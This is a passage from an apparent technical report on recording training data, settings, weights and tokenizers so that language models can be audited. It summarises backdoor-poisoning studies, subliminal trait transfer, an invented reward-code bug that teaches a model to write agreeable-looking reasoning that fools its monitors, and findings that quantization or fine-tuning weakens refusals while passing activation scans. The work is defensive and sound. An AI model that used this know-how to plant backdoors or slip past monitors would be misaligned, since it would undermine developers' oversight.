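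In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They wanted to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how improbable the text is) by more than 50.

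The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference to the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison.

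The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, so an ordinary safety test would have shown nothing wrong.

It would be a mistake to treat 250 as a threshold for the invented model, because Souly and colleagues didn't train a model with 70 billion parameters or on anything close to 15 trillion tokens. The backdoors they planted in pretraining were also simple, making the model produce gibberish or switch from English to German. They didn't test whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean data weakened the language-switching one. Still, the experiments undermine the idea that a huge corpus dilutes a small attack.

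A spot check is also unlikely to find poisoned documents. At the average document length in the Olmo mix, the invented corpus would contain about 9.8 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about one chance in 4,000 of finding even one. Once somebody discovers the trigger, a developer with a full snapshot can search every document for it and look up which models trained on the matches. If the developer kept only a description of the data, it can say only that the filters should have caught the poisoned documents.

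A developer can use a hash to detect changes made to the corpus after the snapshot, for instance by someone with access to the storage system. But if attackers poison a web page before the developer downloads it, the poisoned corpus will still match its hash. Hashing the data after every processing step, rather than only at the end, also helps locate the step where a change came in. Hashing doesn't replace inspecting the data, but it lets later reviewers confirm that they are inspecting the data the model was trained on.

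### The lineage of machine-written data

Developers now train on a lot of text that other models wrote. The Olmo developers trained their larger model on 100 billion tokens during midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining stage. About 58 billion of those tokens came from sources they label synthetic, including reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and other companies' models. For this kind of text, the baseline may need to include more than a snapshot of the words.

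In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes acquired the preference, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried a signal that affects only closely related models.

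Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was much more fragile than it first appeared. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5 7B and generated 10,000 number examples per dataset. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose capacity is set by a number called its rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, though the best rank varied by animal, and it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights.

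The transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, the researchers tried to pass on a love of wolves to a student model, which mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. Under that prompt, it then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. Under Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%, even though the weights and add-on were the same.

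For each generated dataset, the baseline should name the exact model that wrote it, that model's own parent, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the generation seed and the filter applied afterwards. Recording this lineage takes little effort, and the limits of subliminal learning are still uncertain. The effect may have little practical importance, at least for a developer who fine-tunes all of a model's weights, since the experiments mostly concern favourite animals and some model families, such as Llama 3.1, showed no effect. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. The baseline should include the generation seed because Nief and colleagues found that it affected transfer much more than the training seed did.

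If a teacher model is later found to have an unwanted trait, a developer can use these entries to list every dataset the teacher generated and every model trained on that data, starting with the models most closely related to the teacher. A content filter cannot produce that list. The wolf result also gives a reason to record the system prompt used during fine-tuning as a training setting, since a safety team that tested only under another prompt would have missed the trait.

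### Preference data, environments and rewards

For preference data, the baseline needs to show which models wrote the answers, who or what judged them, and which instructions the judges followed, as well as the pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs alone leave out much of what shaped the model. For example, if a contractor's guidelines require judges to mark down any refusal without an apology, the model will learn to apologise when it refuses, but the reason will be recorded only in the guidelines.

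In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data during the run by attempting tasks. A snapshot taken before the run can hold the task prompts, the environment (the simulated computer, website or tools in which the model acts) and the scoring system, but the software has to log the attempts as they happen. For the invented model, 10 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take up 400 gigabytes at four bytes per token, less than half the size of one full checkpoint.

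The scoring system can include a reward model, a set of automatic tests, another language model with grading instructions, or a mixture of these. Each component needs a version and a hash, as do the rules that combine their scores, because doubling the weight on helpfulness changes the training just as replacing the reward model would.

An error in this code can be hard to see from the outside. Suppose the invented model writes private reasoning before each answer, and its developers rely on monitors that read the reasoning for signs of deception. They therefore decide to send only the final answer to the reward code. An engineer updates the function that separates the reasoning from the answer, and for some tasks the whole output now goes to the grader. The grader starts to give higher scores to answers with agreeable reasoning. The model may then learn to produce reasoning that looks good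 instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing, and its scores on ordinary tests might not change.

A hash of the reward code would show only that the code had changed. To expose the mistake, the baseline needs a plain statement of what each grader is allowed to see and a stored sample of what it actually received. An automatic check can then look for reasoning in the grader's input at the start of each run. If the check misses the error or somebody forgot to write it, the team will need the logs to count the affected attempts and decide whether to retrain.

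The baseline also has to link the records of different training stages. *Olmo 3* cites research on models whose earlier training data contained the test questions. Reinforcement learning with spurious rewards improved these models' scores about as much as training with correct rewards did. Someone with only the reinforcement-learning record could easily credit the reward code for the gain.

### Code, settings and the history of a run

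The record of the training code starts with a commit, an identifier for the exact state of all the source files. The commit doesn't cover the code's libraries, so the baseline also needs a list of their versions or, better, a stored image of the software environment. It also needs the model's architecture, including the number and size of the layers and details such as how many previous tokens each layer can use. In the Olmo models, three out of every four layers can use only the previous 4,096 tokens.

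The main training settings are the optimizer, which is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights; the learning rate, which determines how large those changes are; the batch size, which is the amount of text processed before each change; and the numerical precision. The learning rate normally follows a schedule, rising quickly at the start and then falling. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, it rose for 2,000 steps to 6 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell along a cosine curve. Each batch contained about 8 million tokens. The baseline should also record the hardware, including the type and number of chips and how the software divided the model among them.

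A configuration file shows the planned settings, but long runs rarely go entirely to plan. The Olmo developers designed the schedule of their 32-billion-parameter model for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion. Their settings table lists the target final learning rate, 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, while a figure caption gives the actual value, 6.21 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is small and probably harmless, but anyone who copied the table would not have the settings of the actual run. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers lengthened the second half of the schedule to cover the full dataset.

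Pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model used 512 GPUs for the first nine and a half days and 1,024 for the next 35, and the time includes restarts after crashes. The developers improved the training software during some runs, so the speeds they report describe the end of each stage. None of this suggests carelessness. It is what training looks like, and it means that a baseline needs a history with dates or step numbers as well as a final configuration. For the invented model, the history might start like this:

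```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE. Part of training_settings in EX70B-7.
pretraining:
  batch_tokens: 16000000
  planned_steps: 937500
  segments:
    - {steps: 0-212000,      code: 4e1c..., chips: 2048}
    - {steps: 212000-598400, code: 4e1c..., chips: 4096}
    - {steps: 597000-937500, code: 9b72..., chips: 4096}
  interventions:
    - at_step: 598400
      reason: sudden rise in loss
      action: returned to step 597000, skipped 40 batches
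      decided_by: training lead
      evidence: run log 2231
```

The third segment starts before the second one ends because the engineers went back 1,400 steps. Some data therefore passed through the model twice, but the final weights reflect only the second pass. That pass left out 40 batches, or 640 million tokens, which is over a thousand times the amount of text in the poisoning experiments. A data record that ignored the rollback and the omitted batches would be substantially wrong.

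A model can also have more than one parent. The Olmo developers ran midtraining for the 32-billion-parameter model twice in parallel and then merged the results. In supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates before choosing what to carry forward. A lineage entry should include the merge recipe and the rejected candidates with their scores. When developers pick the best of several runs on a noisy test, the winning score tends to overstate the model's quality, and a reviewer needs the other scores to allow for that.

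Different problems show up in different entries, which is a practical reason for keeping more than one kind of log.

| Irregularity | Entry that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Olmo 32B stopped before its schedule ended | Learning rate logged at every step |
| Olmo 7B schedule lengthened during the run | Versioned schedule with the step of each change |
| Chips or code changed partway through | Segment history |
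| Two unstable runs that van der Wal and colleagues found | Loss log for every seed |
| Invented reward code that reads private reasoning | Stored grader inputs |

### What a record can reproduce

Even a good record may not be enough to recreate the same model. Van der Wal and colleagues studied the effect of chance by training small models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They kept the code, source data and settings fixed, while each seed changed the starting weights and the make-up of the batches.

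Overall accuracy barely depended on the seed at most sizes. Agreement on individual questions was much lower. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and both models choose each option equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.25 and *p*ₒ is about 0.625. Two models with nearly the same score would then give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

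Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in loss and poor final scores. The researchers could tell in hindsight from weight statistics that these runs had begun to deviate from the usual pattern long before their scores fell. Predicting the outcome from a partial run was harder and required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

These models were small, and seeds may matter less or more at 70 billion parameters. The results suggest that retraining the invented model from the same recipe with a new seed would produce a model with similar average abilities but different specific mistakes. A safety team could not apply its test results for one model to the other, because safety may depend on how the model answers a handful of dangerous questions. The recipe helps explain how the model came about, but the weights are still the only record of which model it is.

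Complete records let a team run a check by repeating only part of a model's training. For some of their poisoning experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an older family of open models whose developers had published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer state. They loaded a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point of its training, changed the data and continued from there. This let them test how a particular set of documents affected the model without doing a full training run.

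An auditor could use the same technique to test a training log by picking a segment at random, repeating it from the stored checkpoint and comparing the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Parallel hardware makes an exact match unlikely, so someone would first have to set a tolerance, perhaps by running the same segment twice. A large discrepancy would point to missing data, different code or an unrecorded intervention. If the invented run took 6 million GPU-hours, as the similar Apertus run did, repeating 1,000 of its 937,500 steps would take about 6,400 GPU-hours. On 4,096 GPUs, that is a little over an hour and a half, and it would cost around $13,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

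### What checkpoints and data cost to keep

This kind of check needs checkpoints that contain more than weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a checkpoint from which training can resume. The checkpoint stores every weight and the optimizer's two running averages for that weight, at four bytes each. It also includes the step count, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration and a list of the data files. These take up almost no space, but a resumed run depends on them.

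The total is 12 bytes per parameter, so the invented model would need 840 gigabytes. For a real model of 166.7 billion parameters, Tao and colleagues measured 1,863 gibibytes, almost exactly what the formula predicts. Their software rebuilds the working copy of the weights after loading, but some training systems store that copy too, at two bytes per parameter. This raises the total to 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 gigabytes for the invented model.

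Keeping checkpoints more often takes more storage but reduces recomputation. The costs below use 14 bytes per parameter and the earlier assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

| What the team keeps | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenised corpus, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | $1,200 |
| Full checkpoint every 10,000 steps | 92 TB | $1,800 |
| Full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 920 TB | $18,400 |
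| 16-bit weights alone every 1,000 steps | 130 TB | $2,600 |

Repeating the stretch between two full checkpoints 10,000 steps apart would cost about $128,000 in computation. A sensible compromise is to keep full checkpoints at wide intervals and around every intervention, and weights alone in between. The weights are enough for testing how a behaviour developed during training, but not for continuing the run as it was. *PDE-OBS* (2026), an evaluation of neural networks on physics problems, likewise notes that released files with only weights cannot restore the full state of training.

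Raw web pages cost more to store. After cleaning, the Olmo web pool held 8.14 trillion tokens in 36.5 terabytes of text, or about 4.5 bytes per token. At that rate, the invented corpus would take up about 67 terabytes after cleaning. But the Olmo developers started with 26 times as many documents as they had after cleaning. If the discarded pages were about as long as the rest, the invented model's unfiltered text would come to about 1,750 terabytes and cost about $35,000 a month to store. Over five years, that is around $2 million, a substantial sum even compared with a $12 million training run. Where a public archive holds the originals, the team could keep the archive's file names and hashes instead, though the archive may one day remove the originals.

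### Keeping data and deleting it

Developers may have a legal duty to delete some material, which is a harder objection to keeping everything than the cost of storage. In many circumstances, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to have their personal data erased, and it bars organisations from keeping such data longer than they need it. A licence can expire, and a court can order a developer to destroy copies of a work. The same court or another may order the developer to preserve evidence. A baseline cannot settle these conflicts, and safety alone is unlikely to satisfy a regulator as a reason for keeping everything. But a baseline can help developers delete precisely what they need to and record the deletion.

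Data is easiest to delete before training. The Olmo developers removed 4.9% of their remaining PDF documents because of personal information. They distinguished between documents meant for the public, such as a conference paper that lists its authors' employers, and private ones, such as a bank statement with the same kind of details. A baseline should keep the filter and the counts, but it doesn't need the removed documents.

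If one hash covers a file of a million documents, deleting a single document after training makes the whole file fail its check. The team can instead hash each document separately, list the hashes and record a hash of the list in the manifest. When the team deletes a document, it leaves that document's hash in the list, so the list still matches the manifest and every remaining document still matches its entry. For 9.8 billion documents at 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up about 314 gigabytes and costs around $6 a month to store.

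A plain hash of a short text is not anonymous, because anyone who suspects that a deleted record contained a certain name and telephone number can hash that combination and check for a match. The usual remedy is to add a random value to each document before hashing it and to destroy that value along with the document. The team can then no longer prove what the document contained, which is roughly what erasure requires.

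When deleting text from the tokenised files, the software should also overwrite it with the same number of blank tokens. Cutting the text out would move everything after it, and the log of training sequences would no longer point to the right places. The overwritten file will still have a new hash, so the manifest needs a link from the old hash to the new one. *PDE-OBS* is a small working example of such links. In September 2026, researchers republished its data and models after removing identifying details, and released lists that map each original hash to its replacement. They had left the numerical data and model parameters unchanged, but without the lists an outsider would have seen only files that failed their checks.

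Each deletion should have an entry that gives the date, the reason, the person who approved it, the number of documents and tokens affected, and the models already trained on them. The list of models matters because deleting a document from the corpus doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the language-switching backdoor faded only gradually over thousands of steps of clean training, so data can influence a model long after its use in training ends. There is no general legal answer yet on whether a developer must also retrain or alter a model after an erasure request, but the developer has to know which models are involved to respond to one.

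Where the law allows, a team can also move sensitive data to a restricted archive and delete it on a date set in advance, rather than immediately. The team might require two people to approve each access. This suits data that investigators may need in the first year or two after release, when most undiscovered problems are likely to surface. It helps little if someone discovers a poisoned document's trigger in year five, because by then the developer may have only a hash, a source address and a token count. The baseline should mark that part of the corpus as no longer searchable.

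## Weights, tokenizer and chat template

The baseline has to identify the released model as well as the data and settings behind it. Hashes identify the model exactly, but they have to cover the tokenizer and chat template, not just the weight files, because the same weights behave differently when either one changes. A compressed copy needs its own entry and test results.

### Hashing and signing the files

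The invented model's 16-bit weights might fill 30 files of just under 5 gigabytes each. The developer could hash them with a home-made script, but every customer would then need the same script. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format, described by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. One signature in this format can cover weights, configuration files and tokenizer together. Signing and checking take six steps:

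1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. It puts this information into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The subject of the statement is one root hash for the whole model, according to ralphbean, in *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a discussion among the tool's developers.
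4. It signs the statement, so that changing any entry in the list makes the signature invalid.
5. It saves the signed statement in a separate file next to the model and leaves the model's own files alone.
6. The recipient's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

The developer can sign with its own keys, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore, an open-source project that ties a signature to an account instead of a long-lived key. Sigstore records each signing event in a public log that nobody can edit. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to monitor this log, because an unexpected entry may mean somebody else is signing in their name.

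Anyone can sign a model, including someone who has altered it, so the recipient has to decide in advance whose signature to accept. IBM's *Signature verification* guide has Granite users enter the IBM account that should have signed the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) likewise leaves the consumer to choose and enforce a trust policy.

A valid signature proves that the expected party signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. Google (2025) argues that signing could prevent most ways of compromising a model between training and use, from slight edits of the weights to malicious code in the saved file. A valid signature is not evidence that the model is safe, because it would still be valid if the developer had trained the model on poisoned documents.

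Signatures also don't distinguish an approved version from an unapproved one. In the earlier example, the safety team tested Monday's checkpoint and the serving team used Thursday's. Both could carry valid signatures from the same company. The loading software therefore has to check the signature and compare the root hash with the one in the approved baseline. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, the OWASP chapter, requires signature and checksum checks when a model enters deployment and every time it loads, even at level 1.

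Safety results usually arrive after the files are final. If the team added a results file to the signed folder, the folder would no longer match its manifest. ralphbean (2025) proposed changing the signing tool to leave such evidence files out of the model's signature by default, so that evidence can accumulate over the model's life. The safety team can then sign its results separately and include the model's root hash in them.

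If engineers repack a model's weights from 30 files into 10, every file hash changes even though the weights don't. The team can treat the repacked model as a new configuration item linked to its parent, or it can supplement the file hashes with a hash of the values in each weight matrix, which repacking doesn't change.

### What belongs with the weights

| Item | What it controls | Possible effect of a mismatch |
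|---|---|---|
| Architecture configuration | Number and size of layers; how the model encodes the position of each token | Loading fails, or long inputs go wrong without an error |
| Vocabulary and merge rules | Which pieces of text form tokens, and the number of each token | The model receives different tokens |
| Splitting rules | How the tokenizer cuts up text before it applies the merge rules | Numbers or code reach the model in unfamiliar pieces |
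| Special tokens | Where each turn starts and ends | The model runs on past its answer |
| Chat template | Order of instructions and messages, default instructions, date | Safety instructions move or disappear |
| Adapters | Small add-on weights and how strongly they apply | Behaviour from fine-tuning disappears |
| Safety classifier | Which messages the service blocks | Scores change if its own tokenizer or template changes |

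The tokenizer line in the manifest for EX70B-7 would cover the vocabulary, merge rules, splitting rules and special tokens. A full manifest would also have lines for the architecture configuration and any adapters.

This example shows why matching weights are not enough. Suppose a user of the invented model types "Double 1234567". In the approved tokenizer, token 4102 is "Double" with the space after it, token 57 is the digit 7, and three-digit groups have their own tokens, such as 310 for "123". Token 7 opens the user's turn, token 8 closes it, and token 9 opens the reply. The weights receive only the numbers in the right-hand column.

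| Set-up (invented) | Input to the weights |
|---|---|
| Approved tokenizer and template | 7, 4102, 310, 643, 57, 8, 9 |
| Tokenizer groups digits from the right | 7, 4102, 51, 421, 754, 8, 9 |
| Template omits the marker for the reply | 7, 4102, 310, 643, 57, 8 |
| Somebody inserts a new token at position 20 | 7, 4103, 311, 644, 58, 8, 9 |

Grouping digits from the right gives the model "1", "234", "567" instead of "123", "456", "7", but the text is the same and the model may well handle it. Without the reply marker, the model has to infer that it should answer, and it may continue the user's message instead. The inserted token does the most damage because it raises every later token ID by one. In training, 311 stood for "124", 644 for "457" and 58 for "8", so the model receives the number 1244578 and a different word in place of "Double". In all four cases the weight files match their hashes.

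Chat templates differ in ways that affect safety tests. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with a system prompt that told them to avoid harmful content, but tested Gemma 2 without it because Gemma's template has no place for system instructions. A template's output can also change from day to day. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) had to hold the date in Llama's template constant to keep test runs comparable. A baseline should record the date used in the tests and note that the live service uses the current date.

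### Measured effects of tokenizers and templates

Models tolerate unusual tokenization surprisingly well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept each model's weights and vocabulary but randomly split the input into smaller pieces. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When every character became a separate token, the figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Base models did much worse and produced misspelled nonsense, so a tokenizer fault that a chat model mostly tolerates could make its base model's output unusable.

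A different tokenization sometimes improves performance. Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. An engineer could reasonably want to ship that improvement, but it would still be a change to the baseline, since the benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension and don't show how refusals would change.

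The effect of a chat template depends on what the tester measures. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that, in its set-up, applying the models' own chat templates lowered accuracy on all six models, usually substantially, and it left the templates out for that reason. This was sensible for the paper's purpose, but the scores don't describe the model as chat users encounter it, so each benchmark score in a baseline needs a note on whether the testers used the template.

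*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that combining a safety-oriented template with a safety-oriented system prompt raised refusals of malicious prompts by 12.5% on average, with no refusals of benign ones. This is their combined effect, so the template's own contribution may be smaller.

The chat template that developers use during training can matter even more. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions, with and without the template, then tested every model with it. Gemma 2 2B complied with 16.0% of one set of harmful requests before this training, 19.2% after training without the template, and 51.4% after training with it. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B changed in the same direction by smaller amounts.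 Training with the template also made the models better at following ordinary instructions, so developers have a reason to use it.

When only the small Gemma model used the template, it complied with 18.3% of the requests, and the large rise in compliance came only when both models used it. These figures, from Budathoki and colleagues, cast doubt on their view that the damage comes mainly from the template on the small model's side. Either way, a baseline that holds only the final template omits something that shaped the model's refusals. The record of each post-training stage should name the template for the model in training and for any model it imitated.

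### Compressed versions

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of 16 values at 4 bits, or one of 256 at 8 bits. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the allowed values at 4 bits are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 8 bits they are about 0.006 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.2353, an error about 26 times smaller.

The invented model's 140 gigabytes shrink to about 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Actual files are a little larger because each group of weights needs a scale. In the formats Kaya used, this adds half a bit per weight, which would bring the invented files to about 74 and 39 gigabytes.

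A compressed model can pass the usual quality checks and still refuse fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, measured text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample data to choose the rounded values. In the 8-bit, 6-bit and 5-bit versions, refusal rates changed by less than 3 percentage points.

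Kaya compared 4-bit and 8-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found effects in both directions. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so its lower compliance was not a clear gain in safety. In a separate test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B could be pushed into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test, and none of the 8-bit copies changed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

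To find the cause, Kaya added random errors to the weights, equal in size to the real rounding error. Their average effect was close to zero. When the real rounding error was scaled up or down, the change in behaviour grew or shrank roughly in proportion. At half the real error, Llama's ability to predict text was almost unchanged, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, and neither the number of bits nor a routine quality check predicts it well.

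The two studies disagree sharply about the same model:

| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | Test prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Default rounding, Kaya | Jailbreaks | 10.3 points less compliance |
| AWQ, Kaya | Jailbreaks | No significant change |
| AWQ, Kadadekar | Plain harmful requests | 22.7 points less refusal |
| GPTQ, Kaya | Jailbreaks | 5.2 points less compliance |
| GPTQ, Kadadekar | Plain harmful requests | 20.9 points less refusal |

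The prompts, software and judges differ, and the sample data used to guide the rounding probably does too. It is hard to say which difference matters most. In a baseline, "4-bit AWQ" is therefore not enough to identify a model, and a developer cannot rely on somebody else's safety result for a different file made by the same method.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports uneven changes in one model, Qwen3 4B. The 4-bit version went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%, and fulfilled 19.0% of harmful requests, up from 14.7%. Its score for truthfulness on multiple-choice questions barely changed. Each request test had 300 prompts. If the two versions' answers were independent, the rise in deception would be about 2.7 standard errors and the rise in harmful answers only about 1.4, so the second could easily be chance. In a smaller model with 1.7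 billion parameters, 42% of the 4-bit answers were incoherent, so its apparent jump in harmful compliance is hard to interpret.

Other evidence is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work in which moderate compression sometimes improved resistance to jailbreaks and larger models behaved more consistently than smaller ones. This is mildly reassuring for an 8-bit model with 70 billion parameters, which is far larger than any model in the three experiments above.

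However, many answers can change while the average stays stable. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which compression switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. In Kaya's experiments, 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. A reviewer should therefore compare rates over the whole test set and not read much into a few changed answers. But if a prompt is so dangerous that a single harmful answer matters, the team should read the compressed model's answer to it.

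From level 2, the OWASP chapter requires developers to repeat the same safety tests on the compressed version and to keep the results as a separate record. In the invented manifest, the entry for the 8-bit weights might expand to this:

```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE. Entry for weights_8bit in EX70B-7.
weights_8bit:
  version: 7
  size_gb: 74
  sha256: e417...
  made_from: {item: weights_16bit, sha256: 88d3...}
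  tool: {name: ExampleQuant, version: 3.2.1}
  method: {bits: 8, group_size: 64, rounding: nearest}
  calibration_data: none
  signed_by: release account
  safety_results: {version: 1, sha256: 7c55...}
```

### Testing whether safety training has changed

Comparing hashes doesn't help when a file is supposed to differ from the original. A 4-bit copy from a third party won't match the developer's hash, and a customer can't tell from the mismatch whether someone only compressed the model or also weakened its safety training. Some researchers try to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text.

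Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, built a scanner that feeds a model pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as building an explosive and building a birdhouse. It finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups and measures how far apart they are:

separation = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

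A score above 3.5 passes, and a score below 2 suggests that safety training is missing. A second check compares the direction itself with a stored reference for the original model. The scan takes less than a minute on one GPU for the models Messenger tested, which had up to 9 billion parameters.

Messenger tested it on 14 models, classifying each with thresholds set on the other 13, and it got 10 right (71%). It easily caught base models and models whose makers trained them without refusals, which scored below 1.5. Some edits that remove refusals lowered the score, but another rotated the direction and left the score high, so only the second check caught it. One "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B passed both checks with a score of 5.45 and complied with nearly every harmful request. The scores are also noisy. Each depends on 16 pairs of requests, and in 26 of 42 measurements the 95% confidence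 interval included the pass mark.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, offer a likely explanation for such failures. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of these, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. They also trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138, including one version that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. The versions that complied more still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but it had less effect on their behavior.

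The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the answer starts. Versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% in the others. Whether a scanner detects the change can therefore depend on where it reads the activations, and a stored reference is useless without the exact template. However, a classifier for request length, an unrelated property, also got worse at this position after fine-tuning, so a moderate drop there may have nothing to do with safety.

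Compression is an even harder case, because a compressed copy could pass an activation test on the strength of its intact internal structure and still answer requests that the original refuses. Messenger found that 4-bit compression of Llama 3.1 8B moved the scores by at most 4.4%, which seems useful in a tool meant to recognise legitimate copies. However, Kadadekar found that the direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even in compressed models that had lost most of their refusals.

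A failed activation test is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but a model that passes should still go through ordinary safety tests. Activation tests also require access to the weights, so customers of a hosted service need tests that use only its outputs.

### How long to keep the weights

Storing three copies of the invented model's 16-bit weights in separate places costs about $100 a year at the storage price assumed earlier, so cost is not a serious reason to delete them.

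In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Such a commitment goes well beyond what rollback needs, but it leaves open what happens to the weights if the company closes or is acquired. A developer that makes a similar promise could name a successor or an archive to take over the weights.

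Security is the better argument for deletion, because every copy is another chance for theft, and a retired model with dangerous abilities is still dangerous. The team can reduce the risk by keeping old weights encrypted and offline and requiring two people to unlock them. It then has to look after the decryption keys as carefully as the weights, since losing the keys has the same effect as deleting the model.

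The developer should keep each version's weights until several years after the last service, adapter or derived model that depends on them is retired, rather than for a fixed period after release. A customer may still be running an adapter trained on version 3 when the developer has reached version 7, and the adapter is useless without the version 3 weights. The extra years allow for late discoveries, such as the trigger phrase of a backdoor. The team can delete other intermediate checkpoints sooner if it keeps those saved just before and after each intervention.

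Restoring a service also requires more than the weights. From level 2, the OWASP chapter requires a rollback to restore weights, configuration, adapters and safety models in one step, and an archive should meet the same standard. Once a year, someone should load an archived baseline, run a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with the stored ones. A few may differ because of small arithmetic differences between machines. If most differ, the archive is probably missing a tokenizer file, a template or the right software version, and the team is much more likely to find the missing piece while the people who built the model still work there.

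## Serving configuration

The software, chips and settings around a model also shape every reply, and operators adjust this serving configuration far more often than they replace weights. xAI and Anthropic traced a series of failures in 2025 and 2026 to prompts, routing, sampling code and similar settings rather than to the weights.

### What each setting does

| Setting | How a change reaches the answer | What to record |
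|---|---|---|
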